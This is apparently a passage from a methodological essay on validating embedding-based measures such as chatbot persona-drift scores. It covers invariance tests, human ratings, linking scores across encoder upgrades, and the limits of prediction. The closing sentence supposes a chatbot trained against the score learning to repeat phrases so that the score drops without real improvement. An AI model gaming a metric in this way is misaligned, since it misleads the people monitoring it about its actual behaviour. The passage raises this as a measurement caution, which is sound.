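To test predictive validity, Fang and colleagues used the embeddings and background data to predict how 2,204 people in the UK had answered survey questions the system had not seen. BERT-base did best, with a correlation of 0.411 between predicted and actual answers, although it had failed the similarity test. Because a prediction system can reweight an embedding's dimensions and cosine similarity can't, good predictions from embeddings are weak evidence that a cosine score is valid.

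The system reached 0.411, compared with 0.187 for a simple baseline. With random vectors in place of embeddings, it still reached 0.338, so about two-thirds of the improvement over the baseline came without any information about what the words mean.

Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that developers mostly judge encoders by prediction and search, and that scientific instruments need other qualities. Plisiecki proposes four, each with a possible test:

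- Distances should behave in a stable way, which researchers could test by checking whether cosines hold up across subsamples of a corpus.
- People should be able to trace a direction in the embedding space back to words. Annotators who don't know what the direction stands for could look at the nearest words and see if they agree on its meaning.
- Similarity should depend on meaning more than on surface features. The suggested test divides the similarity of texts that differ only on the surface by the similarity of texts that look alike but differ in meaning.
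- Similarities should fit how people organise concepts, for example by matching ratings of how typical a chair is as a piece of furniture.

The paper reports no results from these tests, and the ratio in the third is flawed because it depends on the baseline similarity between texts. In the simple model of anisotropy, suppose the text-specific parts have a cosine of 0.9 for the pair with the same meaning and 0.6 for the pair with different meanings. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 with a baseline of 0 but 0.97/0.88, or about 1.1, with a baseline of 0.7, although the encoder separates the pairs just as reliably. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how often the right pair was closer.

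### A procedure for validating a score

Li and colleagues propose a standard report called the Validity Card. It has five parts: stability under small changes to the method, agreement with an independent measure, distinctness from nuisance features such as topic, separation of groups known to differ (optional), and prediction of outside outcomes. They also suggest testing the score against an outcome that the construct should not predict. If the score predicts that too, something is wrong with the data. They carried out only the stability and distinctness parts on their own example, the gratitude score.

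The card doesn't include tests of equal loadings and intercepts. The procedure in this table is a synthesis that adds them.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the construct | Li and colleagues' protocol, before the card |
| 2. Choose several indicators | Synthesis, from factor analysis |
| 3. Choose unrelated encoders | Synthesis; the card suggests close variants |
| 4. Score the same texts with every encoder | Validity Card, extended to altered texts |
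| 5. Test the levels of invariance | Synthesis, from psychology |
| 6. Check length, topic and style | Validity Card |
| 7. Compare with human ratings | Validity Card |
| 8. Report the result | Validity Card, with additions |

A company that wants to measure persona drift in a customer-service chatbot, for example, would start by writing down what counts as drift. A switch from polite to sarcastic would count, but a new topic wouldn't. Shorter answers are a harder case, so the company has to decide at this stage whether length is part of the construct or a nuisance variable. It would also collect examples of high, low and borderline drift, and ask people who know the persona whether the scores for these examples make sense.

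The company then needs at least four indicators, preferably from separate pieces of text, such as the chatbot's answers to four questions about its role. Li and colleagues recommend swapping between close variants of an encoder, which tests stability. To come closer to testing validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense, the company should pick encoders from different developers with different training data. Public leaderboards are only a partial guide to choosing them. Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, asked experts to arrange policy statements by similarity and compared 32 embedding models with the experts' arrangements. The models' ranking by agreement with the experts correlated at 0.62 with their ranking on a leaderboard, and the model closest to the experts ranked only 14th on that leaderboard.

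Every encoder then scores the same conversations, cut into the same pieces and compared with the same reference texts. The sample should come from the company's real logs and include enough conversations with serious drift, since an alarm has to work on those. It should also include altered copies, such as ones with answers paraphrased, shortened or deliberately changed in tone. The company sets aside part of the sample for a final check.

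The company then runs the configural, metric and scalar tests in a model that treats each conversation as one case scored by several encoders. If the loadings or intercepts differ between encoders, it can rescale the scores and test again on the data it set aside. It should also examine the differences between encoders in score units. If the score will be used to compare chatbots or languages, the company has to repeat the tests with those as the groups.

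Encoders can share an error even when the score is invariant across them, so the company checks how well length, topic and style predict the score. It also tests whether adding the score to those features improves predictions of human labels, as Li and colleagues did for gratitude. The shortened copies test the effect of length more directly. If cutting an answer in half moves the score as much as changing its tone, the score is not ready for use.

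Human ratings should cover enough conversations to estimate their correlation with the score reasonably precisely. For a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.64 with 90 conversations and from about 0.41 to 0.58 with 300. Raters should also judge something the score is not supposed to measure, such as how far the topic moved, so that the company can see which rating the score correlates with more strongly. Agreement between raters roughly indicates how well a score could match their ratings. In the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, the best models fell 16 to 27 percentage points short of the agreement between experts.

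A validation report should name the encoder and its version, the reference, any threshold, and how the researchers split and pooled the text. It should also include the tests that failed. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing their benchmark checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item, and the same practice would work for embedding-based scores.

### Matching claims to evidence

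Few users need every level of invariance. What they need depends on what they want to claim:

| Claim | Invariance needed | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This text drifted more than that one | None across encoders if one encoder does all the scoring; similar rankings across encoders for a general claim | Rank correlation with human ratings; checks for length and topic |
| System P drifts more on average than system Q | Equal loadings and intercepts for P and Q | Human ratings of both systems; the same result with answers of matched length |
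| This system drifts more than it did last year | Equal loadings and intercepts in both periods | A fixed encoder version or linked scores; a similar mix of users and topics |
| This conversation has crossed the alarm threshold | Equal loadings and intercepts wherever the same threshold applies | Misses and false alarms on new conversations; a small enough error in individual scores |

Researchers most often claim too much when they compare two systems. Encoders can all share a bias toward one system, but human ratings can reveal it. If readers judge conversations from systems P and Q to have drifted equally, but those from P get higher drift scores, the score is biased in Q's favour.

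When tracking scores over time, the company can rescore a fixed set of texts every week. If those scores change, the provider has altered the encoder, or somebody has altered the software around it.

### Linking scores after an encoder upgrade

A company will eventually have to replace its encoder, either because it wants a better one or because the provider withdraws the old one. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a proposal to apply the evidence for an old test to a new test that predicts it. They accept this only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own. By that standard, most new encoders would need some validation of their own.

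The cleanest solution is to rescore the whole archive, including the reference texts, with the new encoder. This takes little compute, but it is impossible if the company has deleted old conversations for privacy reasons and kept only their scores. In that case, the company needs an overlap sample, a set of conversations scored with both encoders, which it has to collect before the old encoder becomes unavailable.

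Test developers call the next step linking. The simplest version gives the two sets of scores the same mean and spread. If x is a score from the new encoder, its equivalent on the old scale is

$$x^{*}=\bar{y}+\frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(x-\bar{x})$$

where ȳ and s_y are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores in the overlap sample, and x̄ and s_x are those of the new ones. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the new ones 0.36 and 0.08. An old alarm threshold of 0.30 is two standard deviations above the mean, so its equivalent is 0.36 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.52.

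Predicting the old score from the new one by regression pulls the predictions toward the mean. If the two encoders' scores correlate at 0.9 and are normally distributed, an alarm at a predicted score of 0.30 would go off for 1.3% of conversations instead of 2.3%.

Linking keeps the number of flagged conversations the same but doesn't guarantee that they are the same conversations. At a correlation of 0.9, the new encoder would flag only about 59% of the conversations that the old one flagged. At 0.98, it would flag about 81%. So even with a correlation that looks excellent in a paper, reviewers may see a substantially different set of conversations. A sound validation would have them read a sample of the conversations that only one encoder flagged and judge which encoder was right.

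The overlap sample should contain many conversations with high drift, because encoders disagree most about distant texts. It should also cover each language and type of conversation separately. If the formula that fits short English chats gives the wrong values for long German ones, the company needs two formulas or a new threshold based on fresh ratings.

### The cost, and whether prediction is enough

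Most of this procedure takes little compute for encoders. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end GPUs, but they had to run 53 language models to get answers. A company that compares encoders doesn't need that compute.

Human ratings take more time. If three raters each spend two minutes on each of 300 conversations, the ratings take 30 hours. In Rystrøm and colleagues' study, six experts worked for half a day in a workshop, and another six spent 1 to 1.5 hours each online. The model rankings barely changed when the researchers dropped some of the experts, though a panel from a different field might have ranked the models differently. A small team could reasonably begin with one unrelated encoder, a set of shortened answers and 100 rated conversations, and leave the factor model until it needs to use the score to compare systems.

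A company might object that it doesn't care what its score measures, as long as the score predicts incidents such as complaints or broken rules. Cronbach and Meehl would partly agree. They point out that an employer may use a block test because it predicts something that matters on the job, even if the employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks.

Messick (1986), in *The Once and Future Issues of Validity*, holds that the meaningfulness and usefulness of conclusions from a score are inseparable. Meaning matters even for the block test, which is useful to an employer who has no idea why it works. If the job changes, the employer has to find out what the test measures or collect new data to tell whether it still applies.

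A score can serve as an alarm for one chatbot, with one encoder and a stable group of users, if it predicts incidents and the company records them reliably and keeps checking the alarm against them. The company then doesn't have to decide whether the score reflects persona drift, length or something else.

Serious incidents are usually too rare for this to work well. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations end in one, and an alarm catches 9 of them but goes off for 5% of the rest. That makes about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. With only 10 incidents, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The company would also need a new set of incidents after every change of chatbot, encoder or language. Ratings of drift are much easier to collect, but they can replace incidents only if the score measures drift and drift leads to incidents.

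Prediction is also not enough when the company uses the score for something other than an alarm. If it advertises that its chatbot drifts less than a competitor's, it needs evidence that the score measures drift, and a correlation with complaints about its own chatbot doesn't provide that. If it trains the chatbot to get lower scores, the chatbot may learn to repeat phrases from its first answer, which would bring the embeddings closer together and lower the drift score without changing the number of incidents.
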